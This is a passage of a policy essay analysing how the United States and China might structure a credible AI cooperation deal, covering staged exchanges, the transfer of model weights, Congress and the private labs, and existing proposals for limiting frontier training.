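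Congress could create a new AI company on Comsat's model and write its international duties into law from the start. But the company would begin without a frontier model and would need researchers and chips that existing labs already use. Comsat could buy satellites from manufacturers, whereas a new AI company would have to license its main technology from competitors. Those labs could receive shares in exchange for the licences, much as telephone companies received Comsat shares for cash. The company would be better placed to run a new joint data centre than to deliver the models Beijing wants today.

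### Promising less

A president could avoid much of the problem by offering only what the executive branch controls. He can issue export licences, provide time on government supercomputers and share some government expertise. Asia Society reports that the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024. Their knowledge of how to run such tests might be useful to Beijing even if the results for particular models stayed secret.

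Suppose a small agreement of this kind is worth 30 to Beijing, requires it to give up 15 and has a 95% chance of delivery. Beijing would gain 13.5 on average. It would lose 10 on average from the full pooling deal at a 60% chance of delivery, so the smaller offer is better.

In return, the president gives up the argument that Congress prevents him from issuing a chip licence. Beijing won't believe it if he can issue one tomorrow. He can still refuse, but he has to defend the refusal as his own choice.

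He could also promise to restrain the labs, though stopping their training would require a new law. Once that law was in place, staff resignations would do little to weaken the promise, because a lab doesn't need staff to stay below a limit. Such a deal would give Beijing security but not the use of American models.

### Contributions in stages

Beijing could also limit its losses by contributing gradually. In the earlier example, it gives up 70 before learning whether the United States will deliver labs worth 100 to it. If both sides instead contribute in four equal steps, Beijing risks only 17.5 before the first American delivery. Each delivery is worth 25 to Beijing, which stops contributing if one fails to arrive.

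Suppose there is one obstacle, such as the founders' consent, and the first delivery shows whether the president has overcome it. If the chance of success is 60%, Beijing gains 30 with that probability and otherwise loses 17.5. It therefore expects to gain 11, whereas it would expect to lose 10 if it handed over everything first. The chance of delivery it needs to accept the deal falls from 70% to about 37%.

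The result depends on what Beijing can infer from a successful delivery about the next one. If each step had a 60% chance of success, Beijing would give up 17.5 at each step for something worth 15 on average, so it shouldn't begin. But if the chance of completing all four steps were 60%, with equal and independent risks, each step would have about an 88% chance, and Beijing would expect to gain about 15 overall.

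Staging has drawbacks for the president. He receives Beijing's contribution more slowly, and both sides can demand new terms at each step. If each step took six months, all of them would take two years, which could easily include an American election.

#### Weights that nobody can give back

The calculation assumes that each American delivery is worth the same, but a single delivery, the model weights, might account for most of the value. For example, the weights might be worth 60 to Beijing and everything else 40. The order of delivery matters because Beijing can keep a copy of the weights even if it leaves the project.

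| When the weights arrive | Beijing's gain if it leaves immediately afterwards | Beijing's gain if both sides complete the deal | Beijing's loss if the weights never arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first step | 42.5 | 30 | 17.5 |
| In the last step | 30, since the deal is complete | 30 | 30 |

If the weights are handed over first, Beijing does better by taking them and leaving. At that point it has given up 17.5 points for something worth 60, and it would have to give up another 52.5 over the remaining three steps to gain 40 more. If handing over the weights accounts for 24 of the total American loss of 40, the United States is 6.5 points worse off than if it had never agreed.

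If the weights come last, the American side has more reason to cheat. By then Beijing has contributed the full 70 but received only 40, and a president could keep Beijing's contribution and withhold the weights. Splitting the exchange into smaller pieces doesn't help much, because half of a model's weights is of little use on its own.

The governments could provide access to the model instead of copies of it. If Chinese users worked with the model on servers in a jointly guarded data centre, either side could stop the exchange without the other keeping a copy. This would require strong security, because anyone who stole the weights could keep them. Beijing would probably value access less than a copy, but access worth 80 would still justify a contribution of 70 if delivery were certain enough.

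Chips suit a staged exchange better than model weights do. Scher and colleagues describe switches that would let either country permanently disable the other's large clusters. They also describe placing important hardware in a third country that could confiscate it. Neither method would recover a copied model. For openly released models, they think governments could prevent major further training but not ordinary use.

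A steady supply of new models would reduce the temptation to leave the project, because an old copy loses value as better ones appear. But this works only while both governments expect another important model. If they thought the next one could let its owner win the race outright, they would treat its delivery as the last, which would again be the hardest to trust.

### Concessions that change the coalition at home

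Some of the most useful concessions are ones no American law could produce. Putnam called this synergistic linkage and found it at Bonn, where German growth was linked to American oil prices. Such a linkage doesn't change people's preferences at home, but it gives them a better option to vote for.

For AI, the obvious example is restraint by Chinese labs. Suppose 40 senators favour a limit on training, 30 oppose it on any terms, and 30 would support it only if Chinese labs accepted the same limit. Congress can restrict American companies but not DeepSeek. If Beijing agrees to restrain its own labs, support rises to 70 senators, enough to approve a treaty.

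The same offer could make American labs more willing to cooperate, because it would partly meet Anthropic's condition that the whole industry slow down. Beijing's promise would therefore help the president persuade both Congress and the labs.

A linked concession would work less well for a joint lab, because the owners would still have to share their models. It also has to be public enough that the people it is meant to persuade know about it, unlike Eisaku Sato's secret bargain over Okinawa.

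The drawback is that if Chinese negotiators know their restraint would supply the missing 30 votes, they may ask for chips or more votes for China in return. The United States may still benefit, but its president has become easier to satisfy.

### Showing that this deal will pass and a slightly worse one will not

A president would ideally combine a reliable promise with a firm minimum. Putnam describes how Carter did this before the Bonn summit. Carter sent Robert Byrd, the Senate's Democratic leader, to Bonn, so the Germans could hear about Congress from someone who helped run it. He later discussed his political problems at length with Helmut Schmidt in private. Carter convinced Schmidt that he could not end oil price controls immediately but could do so by 1981.

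The option contracts with labs could work similarly. Suppose they take effect only if the United States has at least 60% of the votes and the weights remain on servers it controls. The president could then show Beijing that the labs have already agreed to a deal on those terms, but he would have to reopen every contract if he accepted 59%. If Congress had also approved a fast vote only for deals that give the United States at least 60%, the legal and commercial limits would be the same.

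This is probably the best way to keep the bargaining advantage of private ownership without making the American promise unreliable, but it still depends on the contracts being hard to change. Separate contracts with several labs would be harder for Beijing to buy its way out of than a single contract, but would take longer to negotiate.

The stated limit has to be true, or close to it. A president who claimed to need 60% when 55% would pass could lose a deal that would have passed if China would accept no more than 58%. Putnam adds that bluffing does particular harm when the two sides are looking for a new combination of terms. For example, Beijing might propose a smaller American vote share but a stronger American veto over dangerous training. If the labs had exaggerated their objections to every part of the deal, Beijing couldn't judge whether that trade would help.

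### What existing proposals ask of private labs

| Proposal | What it asks of labs | How it would secure their cooperation | China's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Join an allied project, which might eventually do all frontier training | Profit, contracts and access to chips | Outside the project |
| Scher and colleagues | Stop large training runs and accept monitoring | National laws and international inspection | One of the two leading members |
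| *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* | Stay below a training limit until governments relax it | National enforcement of the limit | A member alongside the NATO countries |

Belfield's partnership comes closest to pooling, although it excludes China. The United States and its allies would begin with a pilot project, order the next generation of chips in advance and train one frontier model. If that went well, they would pay for a larger cluster, with a new decision roughly every one or two years. Remaining private projects would join later. Companies could withdraw, but Washington would probably make the main decisions.

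The early stages rely on consent, so they should be fairly deliverable. The final stage would be less voluntary than it first appears. Belfield would not ban private frontier training, but he would let the partnership buy the most advanced chips first, or perhaps exclusively. A lab that could no longer buy those chips would have little choice about joining.

Part of the commercial case has also weakened since 2024. Belfield expected frontier computing to become too expensive for almost any company, which would give firms a reason to share the cost. Anthropic alone has since accepted commitments of about $895 billion. Private labs might still want government help with electricity or security, but they have shown they can raise far more money than Belfield assumed.

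The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would not require any transfer of models to China, and companies could keep owning their chips and running existing systems. But its restrictions are severe. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit lower than the amount used to train some models already in use in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the lab would have to give the agreement's technical staff access to all its training code and data. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

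A president would need a new law for most of this, and the ban would end the labs' main reason for raising money. It would also cover research that could produce more capable AI with fewer chips, which would invite constitutional challenges over free speech. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will doesn't yet exist and propose starting with transparency measures and building up to the full agreement. Those measures would be much easier to deliver, but they would provide little evidence that companies would later accept the ban.

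Exit terms determine how long each government's promise protects the other. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limit. A company might accept a temporary halt more readily than an indefinite one. But it could spend the period preparing to expand as soon as the limit ended, or try to meet the conditions without making its systems safer.

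The paper also recommends that a country give four months' notice before withdrawing in extraordinary circumstances, because builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time. It assumes that other members could not physically stop a country from breaking the agreement, so a country would comply mainly to protect its reputation. Four months would let Washington respond quickly if a country outside the agreement started catching up, but would give Beijing little protection against a new president.

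The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a departing country to give 12 months' notice and to remove or disable its large AI clusters under international supervision. This would make leaving very unattractive, but it would also be hard to deliver. A president who wanted to withdraw would have to make cloud companies give up their most valuable equipment, and probably pay them for it, just as he was ending the agreement that required it.

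In a staged pooling deal, the notice period should be longer than the time between deliveries. If deliveries were six months apart and withdrawal required twelve months' notice, a government that announced its departure would still owe the other side about two deliveries. If withdrawal required only four months' notice, it could collect the other side's contribution, give notice and leave before its own next delivery was due.
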